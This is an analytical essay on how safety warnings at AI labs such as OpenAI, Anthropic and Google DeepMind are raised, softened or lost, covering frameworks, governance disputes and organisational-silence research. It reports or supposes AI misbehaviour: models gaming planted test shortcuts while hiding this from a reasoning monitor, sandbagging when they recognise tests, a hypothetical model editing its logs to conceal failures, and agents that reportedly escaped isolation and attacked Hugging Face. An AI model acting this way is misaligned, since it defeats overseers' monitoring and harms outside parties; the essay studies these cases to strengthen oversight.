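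A trend is much harder to report if the lab has no threshold for it. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 because it didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm, and now handles it through other policies. Google DeepMind has a critical level for harmful manipulation. A steady rise in a model's ability to manipulate people would therefore move it closer to a threshold at Google DeepMind but not at OpenAI.

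A near miss can be read as a warning or as proof that the defences work, and people read the eroded O-rings both ways. An AI agent might, for example, try to enter a server it has no permission to use and fail only because someone changed the password the day before. When Google DeepMind judges the remaining risk of misuse, it considers how often related events have happened and how severe they were, so a harmless incident might count as reassurance. The company may also move an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if staff judge that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk remains acceptable. This can be sensible recalibration, but it is also how Thiokol and NASA came to accept more and more damage.

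OpenAI now has a stricter rule for one kind of incident. When its monitoring software detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. The rule applies only to automated alerts, so a researcher's memo doesn't trigger it.

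Doubting a test weakens the evidence it provides but doesn't add new evidence. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result, and Anthropic's August report lists among its limitations the possibility that this is more common than the company believes. OpenAI says that if a model may be underperforming on purpose, its evaluators should find a way around this or assume a conservative upper bound. This is a good rule, but someone has to choose the bound. If a model scores 45% against a threshold of 60%, a researcher who distrusts the result has to argue about whether the true figure is 50% or 65%, and the test can't settle it. OpenAI's September guidelines partly address this problem. According to The Indian Express, they recommend tracking whether models recognise tests and setting thresholds that block further progress, which would give researchers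 a measurement to cite in place of a doubt.

A loss of monitorability can look like an improvement in a model's behaviour. In a hypothetical test, a lab plants a shortcut in 300 coding tasks that lets a model pass without solving the problem. The current model takes the shortcut 60 times and mentions it in its written reasoning 51 times. The new model takes it 50 times and mentions it 20 times. A monitor that reads only the reasoning would detect a fall from 51 cases to 20, or 61%, when actual use of the shortcut fell from 60 to 50, or 17%. OpenAI now evaluates monitorability both during training and before deployment, so a researcher there could report this drop in monitorability as a recognised kind of result, though someone would still have to decide how large a drop is too large.

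Worries about the company's conduct are different because they may involve no fact about the model. For example, a safety team might get four days to test a release when it used to get four weeks. OpenAI lets employees report possible violations of its framework or concerns about how the company carries it out, and Anthropic accepts anonymous reports that it has broken its policy. These channels work well enough when a team skips a test the framework promised, but they don't help much when the company has followed its rules and a researcher thinks they are too weak, or when she objects to the company's priorities, as Leike did.

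### Comparable evidence or early warning?

Managers have good reasons for wanting evidence in a standard form. Suppose 40 concerns arrive in the month before a release and two of them describe serious problems. A two-day delay for each concern would push the release back 80 days. If everyone uses the same tests, a committee can rank the concerns and compare the new model with the last one. Reproducible results protect the lab against a bug in one researcher's script and the researcher against the suspicion that she is exaggerating. A specific request also gives a manager a definite action to approve.

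Researchers can object that this format shuts out warnings when they would be most useful. New kinds of danger are the least likely to have a test already, and a reliable one may take months to build. Building it also takes staff and computing power that managers often won't provide until they believe there is a problem. Columbia's engineers faced the same difficulty, because they needed photographs to make the case for requesting them.

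The labs are not very precise themselves. All twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues examined scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and their thresholds often used words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes OpenAI for not stating what level of assurance it requires.

However, the frameworks can accommodate an uncertain finding when it concerns a danger they list. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Nobody had shown that Astra had crossed the threshold, but OpenAI paused some of its work, The Free Press Journal reported. No such rule would have applied to an equally uncertain finding about log editing.

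A fairer standard would require more evidence for more disruptive requests. Taking away a model's permission to edit its logs disrupts very little, so 12 suspicious runs should be enough. Cancelling a release is much more disruptive, so it's reasonable to ask for more evidence. OpenAI's deep dives follow this logic, because the advisory group can order more research without first concluding that the model is dangerous. But when a finding belongs to no category, nobody has to answer even a minor request.

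### A vague warning, rewritten

Suppose that an engineer at the imaginary lab learns about the 300 coding tasks and writes to the release committee:

"I'm worried about the new model's reasoning. It's getting much harder to tell what the model is doing, and I don't think we understand it well enough to release it."

This may well be right, but a reader can agree with every word and do nothing. A decision memo on the same concern could look like this:

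- Claim: The new model mentions its shortcuts less often than the current one, so the safety case overstates how much misbehaviour our monitor will catch.
- Evidence: We planted a shortcut in 300 coding tasks. The current model took it 60 times and mentioned it in 51 cases (85%). The new model took it 50 times and mentioned it in 20 (40%). The script and transcripts are attached.
- Uncertainty: The 95% interval for the new model runs from about 28% to 54%. We tested only coding tasks, and the new model's reasoning is shorter, which may explain part of the drop. A monitor that also reads the model's actions might catch the rest.
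- Request: Test such a monitor on the same tasks before release. This needs one engineer for two days. If it catches fewer than 80% of the shortcuts, release the model without the option to run code unattended.
- Deadline: Friday at noon, because the committee reviews the safety case on Monday.
- Decider: The chief technology officer, who approves the release. If the answer is no, please reply with the reason.

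In the new version, the engineer names someone who can approve the request and asks for much less than a cancelled release. The engineer also fixes the 80% limit before anyone has seen the result, which makes it harder to change afterwards. If the officer refuses, the engineer will at least know whether he disbelieved the evidence or thought something else mattered more.

The memo may still fail, because the officer may not read it or may care more about a customer's deadline. The engineer could write it only because someone had already run the test. Without those numbers, she could have written only the vague version. The 80% figure is a judgement that others could reasonably dispute.

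The rewriting also narrowed the warning. The engineer was worried that nobody understood the model's reasoning, but the memo is about shortcuts in coding tasks. If the new monitor catches 85% of them, the lab will probably consider the matter closed, even though her original worry may be just as valid as before. People who write memos also tend to get, at best, what they ask for. Boisjoly asked for a team and got one, but the shuttle kept flying.

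### Publication review as a second gate

A finding that doesn't fit a lab's internal format can still gain influence if its author publishes it. Researchers elsewhere can repeat the work and turn it into a standard test, which a lab may later adopt. But the author usually needs the company's permission first, through a process called publication review. This review has legitimate purposes, such as protecting trade secrets and users' privacy and withholding details that would help an attacker, but it also lets a company hold back work that makes its products look bad.

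Three well-known disputes concern research on policy or the social effects of AI, rather than dangerous test results from an unreleased model. So they are better evidence of how review can constrain critical research than of labs hiding specific dangers.

In 2020, Timnit Gebru, co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper about large language models, with the linguist Emily Bender and other co-authors. They warned about the energy needed to train the models, prejudice in training data too large to check, and readers mistaking fluent text for understanding. That November, a Google manager told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors.

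Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, gave the company's account in an email to staff. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper only a day before its deadline, although Google required two weeks for review, and had submitted it without waiting for feedback. Reviewers then found that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. According to Dean, Gebru said she would leave unless Google met certain conditions, including revealing whom it had consulted. Google accepted what it called her resignation.

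Gebru said that Google had fired her. By her account, she had offered to agree on a leaving date if the company rejected her conditions, but it ended her employment immediately, citing an email in which she had criticised its treatment of women and minority staff. She also complained that her manager could read her the reviewers' criticisms but couldn't say who had made them. Colleagues who supported her disputed the importance of the two-week rule, saying internal records showed that almost half of papers arrived for review with a day's notice or less.

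Although one account says Gebru resigned and the other says she was fired, both agree that she set conditions and that Google chose the date she left. If her colleagues' figure is right, late submission alone can't explain why Google stopped the paper. Missing references are a weak explanation too, because authors can add them. Dean may still have been right that the paper was one-sided, and a company doesn't have to lend its name to work it considers poor. But Reuters reported in the same month that Google had introduced an extra review for sensitive topics that year, and had asked researchers on at least three papers not to cast its technology in a negative light. This makes it less likely that the dispute was only about deadlines and citations. The paper appeared at a conference in March 2021.

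Miles Brundage's objection to OpenAI's review was milder. In his October 2024 resignation statement, he wrote that some limits on publishing are reasonable in industry and that he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy. But the company had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything he considered important. His other reasons for leaving included wanting more independence and feeling he had done much of what he came to do. He didn't accuse OpenAI of blocking a particular warning, and the limits he described could accumulate without anyone intending to suppress anything.

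Tom Cunningham, an economist at OpenAI, later made a sharper complaint about the company's economic research, which had been part of Brundage's team until shortly before Brundage left. WIRED reported in December 2025 that Cunningham had left that September after concluding that it had become difficult to publish high-quality research there. In a parting message to colleagues, he described a growing tension between rigorous analysis and advocating for the company. WIRED's unnamed sources said OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish findings about AI's economic harms, while a company spokesperson defended the team's work as rigorous.

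Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in an internal message that the company shouldn't avoid hard subjects. But he argued that because OpenAI was both studying AI and putting it into the world, it had to take responsibility for the outcomes and build solutions as well as point out problems.

Kwon's position is reasonable as a description of what OpenAI owes the public. But making it a condition for publishing would have the same weakness as requiring every safety memo to include a specific request, because people often discover a problem long before anyone has a solution. If OpenAI's economists found that companies were hiring far fewer young programmers because of AI, a government would want to know even if OpenAI had no remedy.

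## Who can act on a memo, and what happens when authority is divided?

The engineer who rewrote her warning for the release committee could easily name the chief technology officer as the decider because her lab was invented. At a real lab, several people and committees share authority over a release, and it can be hard to tell whose refusal would block it. A memo in the right form can still reach only people who agree with it but lack the authority to act on it.

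### Who advises, decides and oversees

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a committee of employees that can only make recommendations. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and controls the resources for any safeguards the group recommends. OpenAI adds that leadership can decide without the group, which has no ability to "filibuster".

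That text dates from April 2025. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that its decisions about whether a model's protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee. The word "may" leaves it unclear whether the group has to see every decision.

The board committee has more power. In early 2025, OpenAI (2025) said the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. That October, OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, still controlled by the original nonprofit. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) sets out several conditions that the state's attorney general secured before agreeing not to object. The committee stays with the nonprofit, its chair can't sit on the corporation's board, and it can halt a release even if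 the model is below the relevant risk thresholds. That last condition is probably OpenAI's most useful rule for a researcher whose finding, such as the edited logs, matches no threshold, provided she can get the committee's attention.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice and that its requests for more data had held up other models. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, calls this encouraging but notes that the committee's members are part-time and that it found no public evidence that they had any staff. As of September 2026, every director of OpenAI's nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board.

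Anthropic's Risk Reports go to its chief executive and board. Under an earlier policy, Anthropic also promised to keep a Responsible Scaling Officer, who decided with the chief executive whether a model could go ahead. The February 2026 version of the policy added a check on decisions to proceed that rest partly on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little danger because competitors' models are already dangerous. The board and a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve these decisions, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. This check seems sensible, since a company can nearly always make that argument by pointing to a rival.

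The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the policy as letting the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust each veto big advances in capability. But he points out that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, and the company had already updated it by May.

Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust to elect a majority of the company's board eventually, and the trustees have no financial stake in the company. But when Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it said a large enough majority of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

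Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, a publicly traded company. In the early 2025 version of its framework, internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council had to approve the response when a model reached an alert threshold. On paper, that gave them more power than OpenAI's group, which has an advisory role. But these bodies consist of the company's own people, and Google DeepMind has no counterpart to OpenAI's nonprofit committee or Anthropic's Trust.

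### Advice without a veto

Suppose the researcher with the edited logs works at OpenAI, and the Safety Advisory Group agrees with her. The group can recommend a delay and explain why, but the chief executive can accept the remaining risk and release the model without breaking any rule. The group's members also know that he, or someone he designates, will decide within a year whether to reappoint them.

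Advice can still influence a decision if ignoring it is embarrassing. OpenAI says it records the group's decisions and reasoning, and that employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, apart from some highly sensitive information. A researcher can therefore find out whether the advisers rejected her argument or the chief executive overruled them, and so whom she needs to persuade next. Outsiders can't see how often he overrules the group, so they can't tell how much its lack of a veto matters in practice.

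### Bing's test in India

It is harder to tell who has authority when one company builds a model and another puts it into a product. In late 2022, Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India. A Deployment Safety Board run jointly by the two companies was supposed to review new models before the public used them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in June 2024 that some colleagues believed the test included GPT-4, which OpenAI hadn't yet released. He said he had been told that Microsoft didn't get the board's approval. By his account, the board then learned that Bing was behaving strangely toward users and did nothing to stop a wider release.

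A Microsoft spokesman first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, Microsoft confirmed that small trials had included an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the safety board hadn't reviewed them beforehand. The claim that the board later took no action, however, rests on Kokotajlo's secondhand account.

OpenAI's directors apparently heard about the test by accident. Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting and mentioned the test, which nobody had brought up in the meeting.

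An OpenAI researcher who had objected to the test would have reported to managers who didn't run Bing, and the people who did run it had no obligation to read her memo. The joint board should have closed this gap, but it couldn't review a test that nobody submitted. Microsoft employees can face the same problem. When Microsoft engineer Shane Jones reported problems with an image generator, the company referred him to OpenAI.

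A partner can also gain a say over a company's safety promises. OpenAI's charter commits the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to building artificial general intelligence, and to help that rival instead. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, worked there. He wrote in his notes at the time that, as the deal closed, he discovered Microsoft had obtained a veto over any merger with such a rival, according to Tech Brew's summary of a *New Yorker* investigation.

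### Several teams, one warning

Authority can be divided inside a single company too. Before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, several groups of employees had each seen part of the problem. Not For Private Gain reconstructs these events largely from OpenAI's own disclosures. As early as May, one team noticed agents on separate tasks exchanging messages on an improvised board, though the agents should have been isolated from one another. The team didn't grasp what this meant. On June 27, responders linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed cyber evaluations on July 7, and the agents attacked Hugging Face the following weekend.

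Each group made a decision about its own part of the problem (a server to patch, an alert to classify), but it isn't clear that anyone had the job of deciding whether the parts together were a reason to stop. This resembles the invented lab, where the safety team and the engineers each waited for the other to remove a permission. A strange message board does look much more alarming after an attack than before one, and OpenAI's staff were presumably dealing with many other oddities.

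Unclear responsibility seems to have been an older problem at OpenAI. In Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, a former employee described safety procedures as "very siloed" and said that even from inside it was impossible to tell what the company had promised or who was working on it. This is one anonymous person's experience, but employees can't easily report a failing safeguard to the person responsible if they don't know who that is.

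### The promise to the Superalignment team

Some memos ask for research rather than a delay, and research on large models needs a lot of computing power. In July 2023, OpenAI founded its Superalignment team and announced that it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the team's problem over the next four years. When Leike resigned ten months later, he complained that his team had been "struggling for compute", as Transformer reported. OpenAI dissolved the team the same week and said it would integrate the work more deeply into its other research.

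Leike complained on the record, but estimates of the shortfall come from unnamed sources. Obsolete cites a Fortune report that the team never received what OpenAI had promised. According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* later put the team's share at 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, much of it on the oldest hardware.

These figures and the promised 20% may not measure the same thing, so the gap may be less damning than it looks. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing by July 2023. Its promise of 20% would come to 20 units over four years, or 5 a year if spread evenly. If the company grew quickly and used 250 units in the next year, those 5 units would be 2% of the total. A team with 2% could therefore be getting what the announcement literally offered. If the announcement meant a fifth of all computing, the team would be getting a tenth of what it was promised.

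The ambiguity favoured the company. Leike's team could cite OpenAI's public pledge but could not enforce it, because the leadership that made the pledge also controlled the computers. Boisjoly had much the same trouble with his understaffed team at Thiokol.

### When the recipient's job disappears

Someone has to keep track of a danger that builds slowly, and that is difficult when a company keeps reorganising. OpenAI said its late-2023 framework gave the daily work to a Preparedness team, which would report regularly to the Safety Advisory Group. A researcher who wrote to the team's head, Aleksander Mądry, in June 2024 would have had to start again with Joaquin Quiñonero Candela in July. Candela stepped down the following spring. By then, Obsolete reported, OpenAI had spread the work across several teams. Dylan Scandinaro took over in February 2026 and held the role for about five months.

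The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July 2026 and divided its work among senior staff elsewhere. An OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The spokesperson said that leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The two accounts differ on whether a team still exists, but TNW notes that the division of the work among those leaders isn't in dispute.

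Earlier that month, OpenAI had put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems for two years, left. According to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a product.

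Chen has a point, because safety researchers who see a model only at the end have to argue against a launch date, as Thiokol's engineers did. In August, Glaese defended a stoppage. She said researchers couldn't continue their training runs until the runs met new safety requirements, for "as long as it takes to get there", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. This is good evidence that someone responsible for both research and safety can hold up research. But it came a few weeks after a very public break-in, when almost any safety chief would have had support. The critics worry about ordinary months, when the same executive has to weigh a researcher's memo against her own research schedule.

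People also take knowledge with them when they leave. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that of about 30 people at OpenAI working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, only about 16 remained by August 2024. Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired the Safety Advisory Group in April 2025, left the company in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). A successor inherits the files, but probably doesn't know about a spoken promise to look at a problem again after launch.

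### Leopold Aschenbrenner writes to the board

If managers can't or won't act, a researcher might go to the board. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, did this in 2023, according to his June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He had written a memo arguing that the company's security was far too weak to stop a foreign government from stealing its models or key technical secrets, and colleagues, including some in the leadership, had called it helpful. After a serious security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of board members. He said managers were unhappy about this and gave him a formal warning.

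OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner and his colleague Pavel Izmailov in April 2024. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that the company accused both of leaking, though it wasn't clear what. Aschenbrenner said his supposed leak was a planning document on safety and security, which he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback after removing anything sensitive. He also said OpenAI had told him the security memo was a major reason it fired him rather than warning him again.

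OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson told The New York Times in July 2024 that the company appreciated the concerns he raised, that they "did not lead to his separation", and that it disagreed with how he described its security.

The dismissal and the accusation of leaking are well established, but the evidence linking them to the memo is Aschenbrenner's own account. The two accounts could both be true, since he may have broken a confidentiality rule and his managers may have been less forgiving because he had gone over their heads. Directors could read his memo and press the chief executive about it, but they didn't decide whether he kept his job. A researcher who writes to the board therefore reaches people with more power over the company, but can still be fired by managers she may have annoyed.

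### Sutskever's memos and the board's reversal

As OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its six directors, Ilya Sutskever was in a much stronger position. In autumn 2023 he sent the outside directors a memo about Altman. According to Tech Brew, it included a list headed "Sam exhibits a consistent pattern of …", whose first item was "Lying". Sutskever testified in 2025 that the memo ran to 52 pages, that the directors had asked him for it, and that he didn't show it to Altman because he feared Altman would make the discussions disappear.

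Much of the memo concerned honesty and management rather than model behaviour, but some of it touched on safety review. In one example Hagey reported, Altman had told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that OpenAI's lawyers thought GPT-4 Turbo didn't need approval from the joint safety board. When she checked, the company's top lawyer said he didn't know where Altman had got that impression.

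On November 17, 2023, the board removed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The memo contributed, but the directors also had their own grievances, and Altman had recently criticised one of them, Helen Toner, over a safety paper that implicitly faulted OpenAI, as Fortune reported. Still, this is a rare case in which people with clear authority to decide read an internal warning, believed it and acted on it.

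Altman's removal lasted five days. About 95% of staff signed a letter demanding that the directors resign and bring him back, according to Transformer. Microsoft had offered jobs to anyone who wanted to follow him. Other investors pressed for his return, and many employees expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Sutskever signed the letter too and said he regretted his part in the removal. Altman returned as chief executive, and Toner, Sutskever and a third director, Tasha McCauley, left the board.

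Under OpenAI's rules, the directors could dismiss the chief executive. But the company depended on its researchers and on Microsoft's money and computers, and it could lose them all if he left. The formal right to make a decision is of little use if nearly everyone refuses to go along with it.

The reversal can be seen as a useful correction, since the board explained itself poorly and Sutskever conceded in his testimony that he had relied heavily on what Murati told him and hadn't checked all of it. It can also be seen as people with a financial interest overruling the only body meant to ignore such interests. The investigation that followed could have helped settle the question, but the investigators gave employees no way to share information confidentially, according to a Washington Post report cited by Transformer, and produced no written report, according to Tech Brew. They concluded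 that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board in March 2024.

OpenAI's nonprofit can still appoint and remove the corporation's directors, and Anthropic's Trust has a similar power. Neither arrangement has yet faced a comparable revolt. In November 2026, Anthropic announced the start of the roadshow for its stock market listing. The listing would bring in many new shareholders with an interest in the outcome of any such dispute.

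### Why not give one person the final word?

Letting a lab's head of safety stop any release would fix some of the problems in these cases, but it would put a great deal of trust in one person's judgement. A head of safety can misread a test, hold a grudge, or be too close to the people building the model. It is also dangerous if nobody can stop the chief executive.

A simple calculation shows what dividing authority can achieve. Suppose four reviewers judge every release independently. Each objects to 60% of the dangerous releases and, by mistake, to 5% of the safe ones. What the lab gets from them depends on how many objections it takes to stop a release:

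| Objections needed | Dangerous releases stopped | Safe releases stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One | 97% | 19% |
| Two | 82% | 1.4% |
| All four | 13% | almost none |

Suppose each of four reviewers would catch 60% of dangerous releases and wrongly stop 5% of safe ones. If a single objection is enough to stop a release, they catch nearly all the dangerous ones but also block about one safe release in five. If all four have to object, they miss most of the dangerous ones. Requiring two objections works much better than relying on any one reviewer. So a lab can be right not to let one worried researcher stop a launch alone, as long as the launch stops when a second person agrees.

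These figures depend on the reviewers being independent. If all four read the same one-paragraph summary of a memo, they will tend to miss the same things, and most of the benefit of having four reviewers is lost. The rule also assumes that every reviewer has authority over the decision. If three of them can only advise the fourth, the decision rests on one person's judgement.

At OpenAI, either the chief executive or the Safety and Security Committee can stop a release, so the formal structure is better than the word "advisory" suggests. But the committee depends largely on the company's management for information. Delaware Department of Justice officials secured the committee chair's right to receive any additional safety information given to the corporation's directors, which helps only if someone tells the directors. As of September 2026, it wasn't public whether, before the attack on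 Hugging Face, anyone had told the committee about the agents' earlier escapes.

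## Why do researchers soften, delay or withhold warnings?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release, but only over a danger its members know about. They rely on people lower down to report problems fully and forcefully, starting with the researcher who found the problem. She may leave out her most worrying conclusion, wait for better data, or write nothing. Labs have no record of warnings that were never written, so most of the research on this behavior comes from other workplaces.

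### Fear and futility

Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational Silence*, argued that silence can characterise a whole organisation, not just a few timid people. On their theory, managers who dislike criticism and think they know best keep decisions to themselves and give staff few ways to raise concerns. Employees then develop a shared belief that speaking up is unwise. In NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*, they write that employees hold this belief because they expect to suffer for speaking up and expect it to change nothing. They also cite a survey of 845 line managers, in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly.

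For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees who were taking part-time MBA classes at a large urban university and worked in industries such as consulting, financial services and advertising. Thirty-four of them (85%) could recall at least one important concern that they hadn't felt able to raise, though a single occasion in a whole career was enough to count. Roughly half were usually comfortable speaking up. The issue they most often withheld (37.5%) was a concern about the competence or performance of a colleague or supervisor.

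Milliken and colleagues found that employees stayed silent mainly because they feared being labeled negatively or damaging a relationship. Futility came third, according to NYU Stern, which quotes an employee who thought a comment "was unlikely to change anything". Much of the fear was therefore about what colleagues would think, and a company can't remove that just by promising not to fire anyone.

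Fear and futility call for different remedies, as a rough model shows. A researcher who weighs up the consequences will write a memo if

*pB* > *qC* + *T*,

where *p* is the chance that the memo changes the decision, *B* is how much that change is worth to her, *q* is the chance that she suffers for it, *C* is what she would lose, and *T* is the trouble of writing it. Suppose she would give up $1 million of her own money to see the problem fixed, and she holds shares worth $3 million that she would lose if the company fired her. If *p* is 10% and *q* is 5%, the expected benefit is $100,000 and the expected loss is $150,000, so fear keeps her quiet. A guarantee that she will keep her shares would probably change her mind. But if *p* is only 0.1%, the expected benefit falls to $1,000, and she may decide that the memo isn't worth a weekend's work even if she is perfectly safe.

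*Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, a 2021 meta-analysis by Elad Sherf, Michael Parke and Sofya Isaakyan, found that speaking up was more closely related to whether people thought they had influence, while withholding concerns was more closely related to whether they felt safe. A researcher can argue at length about a test and never mention what worries her most, so a lab with lively meetings may still have researchers who withhold concerns.

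The two causes can also share a source. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* (2014) describes research in which Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan identified a feeling of powerlessness as one reason employees stay silent. Someone with little power has less chance of changing a decision and less protection if she annoys the person who made it.

### Unspoken rules about speaking up

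People don't always make this calculation. James Detert and Amy Edmondson argued in *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011) that employees also follow rules they have absorbed over the years and rarely examine. They began with interviews of nearly 200 people at a large high-technology company, and then used surveys to test whether the same beliefs existed elsewhere and helped explain silence. They measured five:

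- The boss will take criticism of a project personally if he helped create it.
- You need solid data or a solution before you speak.
- You shouldn't go over your boss's head.
- You shouldn't embarrass your boss in front of others.
- Speaking up will hurt your career.

A rule like this can be sensible in one job and harmful in another. *A Multi‐Level Approach to Direct and Indirect Relationships between Organizational Voice Climate*, a later study of team managers and silence, also questions the common assumption that employees stay quiet only after deliberately weighing the risks and benefits. If some employees stay quiet without weighing them, an anonymous hotline may do little for those who never consider using it.

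Much of the delay comes from the rule about solid data. The researcher who found the edited logs had 12 cases in 200 runs, which put the true rate between about 3.5% and 10%. If she holds back her memo for ten days to complete 1,000 runs and finds 60 cases, the range narrows to 4.7% to 7.6%. Her result now looks much stronger, but the release is eleven days away instead of three weeks, and removing the model's permission to edit its logs was a good idea at either end of the original range. Labs encourage this kind of delay when they ask for evidence in a standard form.

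Researchers who go over a boss's head can be disciplined for it. Leopold Aschenbrenner said OpenAI gave him a formal warning after he sent his security memo to board members. Colleagues who hear a story like that can conclude that going to the board is risky, even without a written policy against it.

### Why softening can work

Researchers who soften a warning may be right about how their managers would react to a blunter one. In *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (2012), Ethan Burris compared employees who challenged existing practice with employees who spoke in support of it. In one field study and two experiments, managers rated the challengers as worse performers and were less likely to endorse their ideas. Managers also saw the challengers as less loyal and more threatening. The field study alone could have meant that weaker employees complain more, but the experiments help rule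 that out.

A 2017 meta-analysis by Melissa Chamberlin, Daniel Newton and Jeffrey LePine also found that employees who suggested improvements tended to have better performance ratings, while those who warned about harmful practices tended to have worse ones. This correlation doesn't prove that the warnings caused the worse ratings.

Suppose the researcher can write either of these sentences:

"We shouldn't release this model until we know why it hides its failures."

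"Removing the log permission would make our monitoring stronger at launch."

Burris's evidence suggests that a manager is more likely to accept the second, and it would get the permission removed. But it assumes the launch will go ahead and leaves out why she is worried. If the model turns out to hide failures in some other way, nobody will remember that she suspected it.

### How a warning fades on the way up

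Each reader who passes on a memo also has to shorten it. The warning about the edited logs might change like this:

- The researcher's private notes: "The new model hides its failures. It edited its logs in 12 of 200 runs, and the old model did it once. Its reasoning usually doesn't mention the edit. We shouldn't release it like this."
- The summary at the top of her memo: "The new model sometimes edits its logs after failing a task (12 of 200 runs, up from 1). An instruction to leave the workspace clean may explain this. I recommend repeating the test and removing the permission before release."
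- Her manager's note to the safety team: "Some log edits in testing, possibly caused by the prompt. Worth a rerun."
- The safety team's entry for the release committee: "Logging anomaly under investigation. No framework threshold reached."
- The committee's line to executives: "No blocking issues. One follow-up on logging."

Nobody in this chain lied. The manager kept the most innocent explanation because it was the easiest to check, and the safety team correctly reported that the finding matched no threshold. But the manager left out the comparison with the old model and the request to remove the permission. Executives who approve the release after reading the last line don't know what the researcher asked for, so they haven't overruled her.

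Several small reductions in a risk estimate can change a decision. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 40% chance that a model hides failures on purpose, and executives would postpone the release at 25%. She lowers her estimate by a quarter to avoid sounding alarmist, and writes 30%. Her manager and the safety team each lower the figure they receive by another quarter, which leaves about 17%, below the threshold for postponing. Executives who knew about this habit could correct for it, but if they suspect safety staff of exaggerating, they will lower the figure again.

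NASA may have had a gap of this kind. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the very low ones from management. Feynman considered poor communication between the two groups a possible explanation, but he didn't establish the cause. Managers may have given low estimates because optimism served their interests, even if nobody had softened the reports they received.

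Executives can't read every memo, so some shortening is necessary, and a manager may rightly tone down a claim that goes beyond its evidence. The damage is greatest when a summary leaves out what the researcher asked for, because the people further up then have no request to approve or refuse.

### What AI lab staff have reported

*Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) describes an early report that the US State Department commissioned from the company Gladstone AI. Gladstone spoke with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Some employees privately criticised their lab's attitude to safety, its security, or its ability to contain a very capable system. Many who shared such concerns expected that they would lose influence over later decisions if they went public. The report dates from March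 2024, before most of the current safety frameworks. It also relied on anonymous excerpts from people who chose to talk, so it can't show how common these views were even then.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who report problems at AI companies, has interviewed current and former lab employees. Its *Call on AI Companies* reports that many don't know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. One interviewee expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another felt uncomfortable even asking how the procedure worked. The document doesn't give the number of interviews, and an organisation that helps whistleblowers probably hears more from worried employees than contented ones.

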